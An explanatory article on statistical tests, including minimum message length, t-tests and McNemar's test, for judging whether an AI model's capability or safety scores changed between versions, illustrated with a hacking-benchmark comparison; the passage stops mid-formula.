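# Minimum message length tests as evidence that an AI model's capability or safety has changed between versions

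## Comparing two versions of a model on a test

Companies that build AI models often judge an update by giving the old and new versions the same test and comparing the scores. The scores nearly always differ, partly by chance, because a test has a limited number of questions and a model does not answer the same question identically every time. The difference may also reflect a real change in what the model can do. The most familiar statistical method for telling the two apart is the t-test, which dates from 1908. In 2022, the statisticians Enes Makalic and Daniel Schmidt developed an alternative to the t-test based on minimum message length (MML), a Bayesian principle for choosing the hypothesis that allows the data to be stated in the shortest message.

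### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on a vast body of text. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify a model, so it first removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the effect on Moonshot's in-house hacking test. A version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had solved 85.7%.

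Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, described the tasks as reconstructions of real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has up to three attempts to write an attack that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment and retrieves a hidden string. Antipov wrote that the 9.5-point gap came from deliberate intervention and was not an accidental side effect. The design gives this some support, since Moonshot built both versions to the same recipe and changed only the filtering. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this "a rare with-and-without comparison", but pointed out that nobody outside the company can check it. Chance could still have contributed to the gap, and estimating how much requires the number of tasks, which neither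 Antipov nor Maier gives.

The published percentages suggest that the test had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks: 19 solved is 90.5%, 17 is 81.0%, 7 is 33.3% and 18 is 85.7%. Among tests with fewer than 220 tasks, only those with a multiple of 21 can produce all four scores. This inference assumes that a score is the share of tasks solved, that every model faced the same tasks and that each task counted once. A test with many hundreds of tasks could also produce these scores, though it would take a coincidence. If the count is 21, the fall from 90.5% to 81% is a difference of two tasks.

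### A score as an estimate

To say whether two tasks, or two hundred, amount to a change, one needs an idea of what the score is measuring. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating the items of an evaluation (its individual questions or tasks) as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. The version's true score is its average over that whole population, and the observed score is an estimate of it. The usual measure of how far the estimate tends to stray is the standard error. For items that score 0 or 1 it is

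√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

where *s* is the observed score and *n* the number of items. A version that gets 80% on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points, so a true score of 77% or 83% would be entirely unremarkable.

Miller separated two sources of this noise. One is the choice of items, since a different hundred might have been easier. The other is the randomness of the answers, since a language model that solves an item on one run may fail it on the next. In Miller's example, the chances of solving an item are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the randomness of the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Running every item twice and averaging the results cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't remove the third that comes from the choice of items, which only more items will reduce. Moonshot's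 three attempts do not serve this purpose, because counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds raises the score instead of averaging out the randomness.

The standard error of the difference between two scores on separate sets of items is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Moonshot's percentages therefore lead to quite different conclusions for different test sizes. The last column below gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole comparison.

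| Number of items | Items behind a 9.5-point fall | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the true fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 10.7 points | −11 to 30 points |
| 50 | about 5 | 6.9 points | −4 to 23 points |
| 2,000 | 190 | 1.1 points | 7 to 12 points |

With 50 items, the data are compatible with a fall of 20 points and also with a small rise. With 2,000, there is no serious doubt that the score fell, and the size of the fall can be estimated fairly well. These figures are rough because the method is unreliable at 21 items and because the calculation treats the two versions as if they had answered different items, since Moonshot's published totals do not show which tasks each version solved. A small test can still reveal a large change. Even with 21 tasks, the rise from Kimi K3's 33.3% to 81% is about three and a half standard errors.

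### Testing for a change

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, which here is that the two versions have the same true score. For Kimi, the null hypothesis might be that both versions have a true score of about 86% and that one scored higher and the other lower by chance.

The t-test assesses whether two means differ. *Informed Bayesian T-Tests* (Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2017) describes the two-sample form, which assumes that the measurements in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation. Its statistic, *t*, is the observed difference divided by its standard error. With 50 items per version, Moonshot's scores give a *t* of about 1.4. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a *t* at least that far from zero in either direction. Here it is about 0.18, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this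 large roughly one time in six. With 2,000 items, *t* is close to 9 and the p-value is below one in a trillion. The calculation assumes that nothing changed, so a p-value of 0.18 does not mean there is an 18% chance that nothing changed.

The p-value also depends on the size of a difference and the amount of data. Effect size, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation, measures only the size of the difference. For Moonshot's scores, it is about 0.27 whether the test has 50 items or 2,000.

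An analyst picks a threshold in advance, usually 0.05, and reports a change whenever the p-value falls below it. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is how often this procedure reports a change when there is none. If the test's assumptions hold, a company that applies the 0.05 threshold to 1,000 updates that alter nothing will get about 50 false alarms.

The false positive rate rises when one analysis contains several tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four models with equal true scores, gave them 400 shared items and tested all six pairs. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, a standard remedy called the Bonferroni correction, reduced that to 4%. A developer faces the same problem when they check one update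 on a dozen evaluations and report only the scores that changed.

A test's power is how often it detects a real change of a given size. If an update lowers the true score from 90% to 80%, a t-test at the 0.05 threshold, with separate items for each version, will detect the fall about three times in ten with 50 items per version and about eight times in ten with 200. A finding of "no significant change" on 50 items is therefore weak reassurance. This matters a good deal for safety, where the worry is more often a missed deterioration than a false alarm.

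### Weighing one hypothesis against another

Bayesian methods ask how far the data should move someone from one hypothesis towards another. Gronau and colleagues give the rule:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds on a change before seeing the results. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds on a change after seeing the results. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an update changed the score has prior odds of 1 to 4. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a change makes the posterior odds 10 to 4, or a probability of about 71%.

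Computing the Bayes factor requires a second kind of prior. The hypothesis that the score changed doesn't give the data a probability until the analyst specifies how large the change might be. The analyst therefore chooses a prior distribution over the possible true scores and averages the probability of the data across it. This choice can change the Bayes factor considerably. Suppose the old version's true score is known to be 50%, and the new version solves 8 items out of 10. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of exactly 8 is 4.4%. If the alternative treats every true score from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the averaged probability is 9.1%, and the Bayes factor is about 2. If the alternative allows only improvements, spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the averaged probability is 17.6%, and the Bayes factor is 4.

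From the same data, and with prior odds of 1 to 4, the narrower prior leads to even odds that the score changed, and the wider one to odds of about 1 to 2. Gronau and colleagues therefore call the choice of prior distributions crucial to a test of this kind. A p-value can be calculated without a prior, but it isn't a measure of the odds that the score changed.

### An example with 100 items

Moonshot's totals leave out the information that matters most for a close comparison, namely which items each version got right. An invented example supplies it. Two versions of a model answer the same 100 items, each once, with these results:

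| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 69 | 11 | 80 |
| **Old version wrong** | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| **Total** | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The score falls from 80% to 72%. The two versions are both right or both wrong on 86 items. The other 14 are discordant items, which one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The old version gets 11 of these right, and the new version gets the other 3 right.

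An ordinary two-sample t-test would treat the table as 200 unrelated results, but both versions answered the same items, and an item that is hard for the old version is probably hard for the new one too. Miller recommended a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two results on each item. When the versions tend to agree on which items are easy, the shared difficulty cancels and the standard error shrinks. The totals are not enough to work out how much it shrinks, because a fall from 80 to 72 could come from 8 items lost and none gained, or from 28 lost and 20 gained. In the second case the new version behaves very differently from the old one, but most of the changes cancel out in the total.

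Test scores are bounded, which causes another problem. When each item is scored 0 or 1, the noise depends on the score. With 100 items, the standard error is 4 points at 80% but only 1.4 points at 98%. An update that changes the score therefore also changes the noise, but the t-test assumes that both versions have the same standard deviation. Near 100%, the usual formulas can give absurd results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) pointed out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a model with every answer correct gets a standard error of zero, as if its score had no uncertainty. For a model that solves 19 of 20 items, the usual 95% interval extends to about 105%.

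Many tests also have too few items. The CLT in that title is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve more and more closely as their number grows. This is why the t-test works tolerably on thousands of right-or-wrong answers, but the theorem gives little assurance for a few dozen. Bowyer and colleagues listed several prominent tests of that size, including AIME, with 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning contests. Specialist items are expensive to write, so tests of advanced or dangerous abilities are often small. When the British and American government institutes for AI testing assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability, their estimate had an unusually wide confidence interval because it rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark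 for the same kind of skill, has 898. A fall from 90.5% to 81% would be nearly six standard errors on a test of that size, but little more than one on a test of 41.

Statisticians would analyze the 100-item table in different ways. One view is that the analyst should report how much shorter a message describing the results becomes when it allows for a change, and read that saving as odds. Whether such odds are "calibrated" depends on which meaning of the word is used. A second view is that the procedure must keep false alarms below a rate fixed in advance, whatever statistic the analyst uses. A third is that the analyst should estimate how far the true score moved, and how uncertain that estimate is, instead of asking whether it moved.

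## The message-length t-test and the case for it

Suppose someone has to send a model version's results on a 100-item test to a colleague who has the list of items but not the results. Sending one bit per item, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, takes 100 bits. If the version got 80 items right, a code with short codewords for common patterns makes the message shorter, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. The colleague can decode it only if they know which score the code assumes, so the message has to start with that score. The score takes about 3 bits and the results about 73, for a total of about 76. For a version that got 52 items right, the same method takes about 103 bits, so sending one bit per item is shorter.

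Minimum message length makes this comparison a rule of inference. *Introduction to Minimum Message Length Inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) divides the message into an assertion followed by a detail. The assertion states a hypothesis, including the values of its unknown quantities (the parameters). The detail encodes the data on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. The codelength is the combined length of the two. A more elaborate hypothesis takes longer to state but usually fits the data better, so it is justified only if it shortens the detail by more than it lengthens the assertion. In the example, 80 right answers out of 100 justify a departure from 50%, but 52 do not.

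### Why a shorter message means a more probable hypothesis

The link between length and probability comes from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. In the most economical code, an event of probability *P* has a codeword of length −log *P*, so common events get short codewords and rare ones long codewords. The online introduction *Minimum Message Length (MML)* combines this with Bayes's theorem. For a hypothesis *H* and data *D*,

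codelength = −log *P*(*H*) − log *P*(*D* | *H*) = −log *P*(*H* | *D*) − log *P*(*D*).

The final term depends only on the data, so it is the same for every hypothesis. The hypothesis with the shortest message is therefore the most probable given the data, and the difference between two message lengths is the logarithm of the posterior odds. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nit, about 1.44 bits. A message 2.3 nits shorter corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in favor of its hypothesis.

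The method still uses a prior, which is built into the assertion. The sender and the colleague must agree on a code before either sees the data, and a code that gives some hypotheses shorter codewords treats them as more probable. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, count this in the method's favour because anyone who chooses a code has chosen a prior, whether they admit it or not.

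Minimum message length began as a method of classification. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, noted that existing methods for grouping specimens by their measurements gave different groupings, with no objective standard for choosing between them. They proposed that the best classification is the one that allows the shortest record of all the measurements. The record lists the classes, describes the typical member of each, and then gives each specimen's class and its deviations from that typical member. Extra classes shrink the deviations but take space to describe. Wallace and Boulton wrote a program called Snob to search for the classification with the shortest record, and showed that minimizing the record's length amounts to choosing the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

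They also had to decide how precisely to state a parameter. An average can have any number of decimal places, and each one lengthens the assertion. Suppose the sender rounds the mean of *n* measurements to the nearest multiple of some step *b*. Stating the mean costs −ln *b* nits plus a constant, so a larger step shortens the assertion. But the rounding error then lies anywhere between −*b*/2 and *b*/2, its average square is *b*²/12, and the worse fit adds *nb*²/(24σ²) nits to the detail, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements. The total is smallest when

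*b* = σ√(12/*n*),

which is about three and a half standard errors. At that step size, rounding adds half a nit to the detail on average.

For a version that gets 80 of 100 items right, σ is 0.4 and the best step is almost 14 percentage points. The code then needs only about seven different scores, and identifying one takes a little under 3 bits. Stating the score as exactly 80% would use extra bits on digits that are mostly noise.

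### The MML87 formula

The exact version of the method, strict MML, requires the best possible codebook for every data set that might have occurred, and for most problems nobody can compute it. Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, developed an approximation that needs only the data actually observed. Statisticians call it MML87. For a hypothesis with *k* parameters, written together as θ, the codelength in nits is

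−ln *h*(θ) + ½ ln *J*(θ) + (*k*/2) ln κ + *k*/2 − ln *f*(*y* | θ).

| Term | What it costs |
|---|---|
| −ln *h*(θ) | The prior. Here *h* is the prior density, so parameter values that seemed implausible beforehand take longer to state. |
| ½ ln *J*(θ) | Precision. *J* is the Fisher information (with several parameters, the determinant of a matrix), which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of θ. Sharper data justify more digits. |
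| (*k*/2) ln κ | The quantization constant, which reflects the shape of the cells into which rounding divides the possible values. It is 1/12 for one parameter, about 0.0802 for two and 0.0785 for three. |
| *k*/2 | The expected loss of fit from rounding, half a nit per parameter. |
| −ln *f*(*y* \| θ) | The fit. The more probable the data *y* are under the stated values, the shorter the detail. |

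The precision term is the one that grows with the amount of data, because Fisher information is proportional to the number of independent observations, *n*. Stating each extra parameter therefore takes about ½ ln *n* nits plus a constant. Going from 100 items to 10,000 adds only 2.3 nits per parameter, while the amount by which a parameter that captures something real shortens the encoding of the data grows in proportion to *n*.

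MML87 is reliable when the assumptions used to derive it hold. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, derived it from strict MML by assuming that there are enough data for the rounding cells to be small, that the fit within a cell worsens with the square of the distance from the best value, and that the prior is nearly constant across a cell. All of these assumptions are less likely to hold when a test has few items or a score is close to 100%.

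The simplest worked case in Makalic and Schmidt has 3 successes in 10 trials, with a uniform prior on the chance of success θ. The message conveys only the number of successes and not their order. The Fisher information is *n*/(θ(1 − θ)), and the codelength is shortest at

θ = (*y* + ½)/(*n* + 1) = 3.5/11 = 7/22,

or about 0.32, slightly closer to one half than the observed 0.3. The rounding cell at that value is 0.51 wide, about half the range from 0 to 1, so naming it costs 0.97 bits. The average loss from rounding adds 0.72 bits. If θ is 7/22, the probability of exactly 3 successes is 26.5%, which takes 1.92 bits to encode. The total is 3.61 bits.

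Codelengths are useful only when compared. In an earlier example, the old version's true score was known to be 50% and the new version solved 8 items out of 10. If the new version's score is also fixed at 50%, there is no parameter to state, and encoding the count of 8 takes 3.12 nits. If its score can take any value, the MML87 codelength is 2.50 nits. The difference of 0.63 nits corresponds to odds of 1.9 to 1 in favour of a change, close to the Bayes factor of about 2 found by averaging over the same prior.

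### From codelengths to a t-test

Makalic and Schmidt built their alternative to the t-test by computing two such codelengths, one for a message that assumes equal means and one for a message that allows them to differ. The model of the data is that of the ordinary two-sample test, with a common standard deviation σ. The two means are

μ + σδ/2 and μ − σδ/2,

where μ is their midpoint and δ is the effect size. The null hypothesis is that δ = 0. A message that assumes it has to state two parameters, μ and σ, and a message that allows for a change has to state δ as well.

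Each parameter needs a prior. For μ and σ, Makalic and Schmidt used the right Haar prior, whose density is 1/(Ωσ). This treats all values of μ as equally plausible, and likewise all values of ln σ, so it makes no difference whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The constant Ω depends on how wide a range the analyst allows, but its value doesn't affect the comparison because it adds the same amount to both messages.

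The prior on δ is a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. The analyst sets its centre, scale and tail weight, and can choose them to reflect what is already known about likely effects. Only the message that allows for a change includes an effect size, so this prior does not cancel when the two message lengths are compared, and the result depends on it.

Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the sizes of the two groups and *n* their sum. Under the null hypothesis, the best estimate of μ is the mean of all the results. The best estimate of the variance, *v*₀, is the sum of squared deviations from that mean, divided by *n* − 1. Putting these into the MML87 formula gives

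*I*₀ = *C* + ((*n* − 1)/2)(1 + ln *v*₀) + ln *n* + ln κ₂ + 1,

where *C* collects terms that both messages share, including ln Ω.

With a change allowed, the deviations are taken from each group's own mean. Let *v*₁ be the sum of their squares divided by *n* − 1, and let *h*(δ) be the prior density at the estimated effect size. Then, very nearly,

*I*₁ = *C* + ((*n* − 1)/2)(1 + ln *v*₁) + ½ ln(*n n*₁*n*₂) + (3/2) ln κ₃ + 3/2 − ln *h*(δ).

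This is approximate because the prior pulls the estimate of δ slightly away from the observed effect, and a computer has to find the exact minimum by search. Subtracting one codelength from the other gives a compact form that Makalic and Schmidt do not print:

*I*₁ − *I*₀ ≈ ½ ln(*n*₁*n*₂/*n*) − 0.79 − ln *h*(δ) − ((*n* − 1)/2) ln(1 + *t*²/(*n* − 2)).

Like the t-test, the message-length test uses the ordinary t statistic, *t*. The t-test compares *t* with a threshold that hardly changes as the sample grows. In the message-length test, the improvement in fit must shorten the message by more than stating an effect size lengthens it. That added length grows slowly with the sample size and depends on the prior.

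The test selects the hypothesis with the shorter message. Makalic and Schmidt describe a difference of about 2.3 nits or more as a substantial preference. Elsewhere in the paper, they follow the convention of calling a Bayes factor above 3 substantial evidence, which is only 1.1 nits on this scale, so they use "substantial" for quite different strengths of evidence. Neither threshold fixes the false-alarm rate in advance.

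### How well it estimates the size of an effect

The calculation that compares the hypotheses also estimates the effect size. Makalic and Schmidt used a simulation to compare this estimate with the one from maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. They drew two groups of 5, 10, 20 or 50 normally distributed measurements each, with true effect sizes from 0.1 to 5, and repeated every case 100,000 times.

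The maximum likelihood and MML estimates were indistinguishable with moderate or large groups. In small groups, maximum likelihood tended to overstate the effect and understate the standard deviation, while MML tended to understate the effect. Under the normal model, maximum likelihood overstates the effect size by about 24% on average with groups of 5, 10% with groups of 10, and 2% with groups of 50. The size of the MML error depends on the prior on δ, because a prior concentrated near zero pulls small-sample estimates towards zero.

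Makalic and Schmidt call the MML estimate the more conservative of the two. A conservative estimate helps keep a developer from announcing an improvement that is mostly noise, but if an update has damaged a safety behaviour, it will tend to make the damage look smaller than it is. This problem is mild for evaluations with 50 or more items per version and serious only for the very smallest.

### The test on the 100-item example

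No published evaluation of an AI model appears to have used this test, so the figures that follow are a new calculation from Makalic and Schmidt's formulas. They use the invented example, in which the old version gets 80 of 100 items right and the new version gets 72. Like an ordinary t-test, the calculation treats the two versions' results as separate samples and assumes they are normally distributed, although each result can only be 0 or 1.

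With a common mean of 0.76, the squared deviations add up to 200 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 36.48. With separate means, they add up to 100 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 36.16. Dividing 36.16 by 198 gives a pooled variance of 0.1826 and a standard deviation of 0.427. The standard error of the difference is 0.427 × √(2/100) = 0.0604, and *t* is 0.08/0.0604, or 1.32. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.19.

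Allowing the means to differ reduces the squared deviations by less than 1%, which shortens the detail by (199/2) × ln(36.48/36.16), or 0.88 nits.

However, stating the effect size lengthens the message. The precision term adds ½ ln(100 × 100/200) = 1.956 nits, and the change in the constants subtracts 0.793, leaving 1.16. The rest of the added length depends on the prior. Two reasonable choices are Cauchy distributions (heavy-tailed Student t distributions) centred on zero, with a scale of either 0.707, a common default in Bayesian t-tests, or 1. The table gives the contributions at the exact minimum, found by a search that changes the fit and prior terms by about 0.01 nits.

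| Effect of allowing for a change, in nits | Prior scale 0.707 | Prior scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better fit | −0.87 | −0.88 |
| Stating the effect size to a suitable precision | +1.16 | +1.16 |
| Prior density at the estimated effect size | +0.86 | +1.18 |
| **Net change in codelength** | **+1.15** | **+1.46** |

Under both priors, the message is longer when it includes an effect, so the test favors the null hypothesis. The odds for the null are 3.2 to 1 with the narrower prior and 4.3 to 1 with the wider one. Both fall short of the 2.3-nit standard for a substantial preference, which is odds of about 10 to 1. The estimated effect size is 0.175 or 0.181, depending on the prior, compared with 0.188 by maximum likelihood.

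These odds assume that change and no change were equally likely beforehand. An analyst who thought there was a 20% chance of a change would give "no change" a shorter codeword than "change", which adds ln 4, or 1.39 nits, to the difference. The probability of a change then falls from 20% to between 5% and 7%.

Much of the preference for "no change" comes from the width of the priors. A Cauchy distribution puts half its probability within one scale of zero. Here a scale of 0.707 is about 30 percentage points, so the prior implies that half of all real changes exceed 30 points, which few developers would believe of a routine update. If real changes are often that large, a fall of 8 points looks more like noise than a real change. With a scale of 0.2, about 9 points, the difference in message length shrinks to roughly 0.2 nits, which is too small to favour either hypothesis. That figure is unreliable,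 because the prior is narrower than the rounding cell and MML87 assumes that the prior is nearly constant across the cell.

If the old version scores 80 out of 100, the new version must score 67 or less before the message that allows for a change becomes the shorter one with the narrower of the two standard priors, and 66 or less with the wider. The difference in message length reaches 2.3 nits when the new version scores 60, with either prior. A 20-point loss is very large, and a developer who waited for a difference of 2.3 nits would miss smaller losses. This is due to the size of the test as much as the method, since with 100 items the difference in scores has a standard error of 6 points.

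Moonshot's 9.5-point gap shows how the number of tasks affects the result. With 21 tasks, scores of 19 and 17 favour no change by 0.9 nits under the default prior. With 2,000 tasks, the same percentages would favour a change by about 34 nits.

### What the advocates claim for it

The broadest claim is that codelength allows analysts to compare different kinds of hypotheses. Makalic and Schmidt point out that an analyst can compare a linear regression with a decision tree, or with a mixture of several populations, as long as they can compute the codelength of each. The hypotheses need not be special cases of one another or have the same number of parameters. For a model update, the analyst could compute a codelength for each of "nothing changed", "the score fell on every kind of item" and "the score fell only on the programming items". A t-test compares two hypotheses at a time, and an analyst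 who runs several has to correct for multiple comparisons.

Advocates also value the method because a codelength can support the null hypothesis as well as a change. With a p-value of 0.19, a significance test has failed to find a change, but no p-value, however large, is evidence that nothing changed. Developers often need such evidence to show that an update left a safety property unchanged. Small tests, though, can provide only weak support for no change. If both versions had scored exactly 80 out of 100, the message-length test with the default prior would favour no change by only 1.96 nits, or odds of 7 to 1. Two identical scores reach 2.3 nits only when each version answers nearly 200 items. The support also grows with the width of the prior, so an analyst can strengthen the case for "no change" by assuming that real changes are large.

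Another claimed advantage is invariance to reparameterization, which means that the answer does not depend on the scale used for a parameter. Some Bayesian methods lack this property, including choosing the value with the highest posterior density. With 3 successes in 10 trials and a uniform prior on the success rate, that value is 0.30. If the analyst converts the same prior to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), the peak corresponds to a success rate of 0.33, although the data and prior beliefs are unchanged. The MML87 estimate is 7/22 on both scales because the changes in the prior density and the Fisher information cancel. Dowe and colleagues present this as an answer to critics who regard dependence on scale as a fatal flaw in Bayesian statistics. Invariance is useful for evaluations because some researchers report accuracy and others log-odds. But it holds only when the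 analysts start from the same prior. Two analysts who choose uniform priors, one on accuracy and the other on log-odds, hold different beliefs and can get different answers.

Dowe and colleagues also argue that MML handles small samples better than maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance of a normal distribution by dividing the squared deviations by *n*, which gives an estimate that is too small on average. Textbooks correct this by dividing by *n* − 1. Dowe and colleagues consider that correction ad hoc, whereas the MML estimate with a suitable prior divides by *n* − 1 from the start, as *v*₀ does above. Maximum likelihood has a more serious problem when the number of parameters grows with the data, for instance when every item has its own unknown difficulty and only two answers to estimate it from. Dowe and colleagues report that MML did better than Akaike's information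 criterion, a popular non-Bayesian way of penalizing complex models, in every comparison they tried. This supports MML as a general method more than it supports using MML to compare two versions, because the ordinary t-test already divides by the right number and was not the method they criticized.

Advocates argue that MML87 saves computation by avoiding numerical integration. A Bayes factor requires averaging over the parameters, which can be slow or unstable when there are many of them. MML87 needs only the best-fitting values and the Fisher information at that point, which can save a lot of computation for complicated models. The saving is trivial when comparing two means. Gronau and colleagues had already reduced that Bayes factor to an integral over the effect size alone, which a laptop evaluates instantly, and the message-length version still needs a numerical search for its minimum.

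The approach also extends to groups with unequal variances. Testing whether two means differ when the variances may differ too is called the Behrens–Fisher problem, which has no exact conventional solution. In *Minimum message length analysis of the behrens-fisher problem*, Makalic and Schmidt (2013) derived codelengths for this case using a uniform prior on the means within suitable bounds. They compared their test with well-known alternatives and reported "excellent performance". An analyst can compare four hypotheses at once, with the means equal or different and the variances equal or different, and choose the one with the shortest message.

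This matters for evaluations because an update that changes the score usually changes the noise as well. The extension best suits graded scores, such as a mark between 0 and 1 for the quality of an answer, because an update could make these scores more variable without changing their average. For right-or-wrong items, the variance is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score. Stating the variance separately makes the message longer than necessary, since the receiver could calculate it from *s*, and two versions with equal means cannot have unequal variances.

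### Minimum description length

Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen developed independently from the late 1970s, is closely related to MML. Both methods prefer the hypothesis that compresses the data most, but MDL does not use a prior. Its best-known code, normalized maximum likelihood, minimizes the worst-case excess over the shortest detail achievable by choosing the parameters after seeing the data. Strict MML instead minimizes the average message length expected under the prior. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the MDL code takes 4.13 bits and MML87 takes 3.61. MDL was also designed to choose a class of models, such as "the two scores differ", while MML was designed to choose a fully specified model, such as "they differ by 8 points".

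For many common models, including the normal distribution with an unrestricted mean, the worst-case calculation that MDL uses instead of a prior gives an infinite answer until the analyst limits the range of the parameters or adds a weighting function that works much like a prior. In *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding*, Wallace and Dowe also objected that the result depends on data that never occurred. They imagined an experiment designed to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, which ends with its hundredth success on trial 469. An assistant then discovers that the equipment would have broken after trial 500. The results are the same, but the MDL codelength changes substantially because the list of possible outcomes has changed. Makalic and Schmidt (2026) have since narrowed the gap between the two schools. In *Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and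 NML*, they constructed a family of codes with one adjustable setting that runs from MML's average to the worst case, and showed that the same construction yields normalized maximum likelihood when applied to the excess length instead of the total.

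## The case for tests with a fixed false-alarm rate

In the 100-item example, the message-length odds depended on how large the analyst expected real changes to be. A developer who has to release a version, or roll back one already in use, may have no defensible estimate of that size. Supporters of significance tests offer a rule that doesn't need one, in which the developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and uses a procedure that keeps the rate at or below that level.

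The limit on false alarms is the same for a developer who thinks almost every update is harmless and a regulator who suspects most of them, so the two can agree on a rule before they see any results. They can also check the false-alarm rate by comparing a version with itself many times and counting the alarms. Checking a prior on the size of changes would take a long record of past updates whose true effects were known.

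A fixed false-alarm rate gives a release rule a definite meaning, which many such rules lack. Because providers change their models without announcing a new version, Chishti (2026) proposed in *Test Before You Deploy* that businesses relying on a hosted model set up "compatibility gates", checks that block an update unless it meets defined standards. Chishti listed choosing reliable thresholds for these gates as an open problem. The false-alarm rate differs from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how many updates really change the score and how often the test detects them.

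### McNemar's test

The ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.19 for the example, but it did not use information about which items each version got right. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar published a test that uses only the discordant items, which one version got right and the other got wrong. The 86 items on which the two versions agree are no evidence of which version is better. If the true scores are equal, each of the 14 discordant items is as likely to favor the old version as the new one, so they behave like 14 tosses of a fair coin.

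The old version won 11 of these and the new version won 3. Fourteen coin tosses have 16,384 equally likely outcomes. The old version wins 11 or more in 470 of them, and the new version does in another 470. The exact p-value is therefore 940/16,384, or 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The exact test can have a false-alarm rate well below its threshold. With 14 discordant items, a split of 11 to 3 has a p-value of 0.057, and the next more uneven split, 12 to 2, has a p-value of 0.013. An analyst who sets the threshold at 0.05 therefore gets a false alarm only 1.3% of the time. The mid-p version of the test is less conservative because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 11 to 3 it gives 0.035, and the analyst reports a change. The mid-p test can slightly exceed its nominal rate, and with exactly 14 discordant items its false-alarm rate is 5.7%. Fagerland,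 Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, described mid-p tests as a balance between exact methods, which are too conservative, and large-sample approximations, which often exceed their nominal rate.

Since the two forms disagree on this example, the analyst has to choose one before seeing the results. The choice matters less with more items. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) simulated comparisons on 500 items, with differences that a large-sample formula predicts a test will detect 80% of the time. The exact test had a median power of 76% and the mid-p test 79%, and both kept false alarms within about a percentage point of 5%. But even a large benchmark can produce a borderline case. Kotawala compared two open models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. One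 model won 295 of the discordant items and the other won 249, which gives an exact p-value of 0.054 and a mid-p value of 0.049.

The test needs the result on every item, which developers seldom publish. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presented a free software library that runs the test. Only total scores were available for its demonstration on nine well-known models, so it had to use a less sensitive test meant for separate samples. Although the benchmark had 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

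### Telling damage from rounding error

Developers often modify a model to make it cheaper or faster to run. Some of these optimizations, such as moving the model to a different chip, are lossless in theory because they leave the mathematics unchanged. But computers round numbers, so doing operations in a different order can change the result slightly, as when (*a* + *b*) + *c* differs from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A tiny difference can change one word of an answer and, with it, everything that follows. This happens even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next word. Other optimizations do alter the calculation. Quantization, for example, stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and may or may not make its answers worse.

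Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used the exact McNemar test to separate real damage from this numerical noise. They chose the one-sided form, which counts only splits that favor the original model, because a developer checking an optimization is looking for losses. On the 100-item example, the one-sided p-value is 470/16,384, or 0.029. This form is more sensitive to losses but cannot report an improvement.

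They also derived the approximate power of the test. If the true score falls by δ and a share *f* of the *N* items is discordant, the chance of detecting the fall at the 0.05 threshold is

1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(*N*/*f*)),

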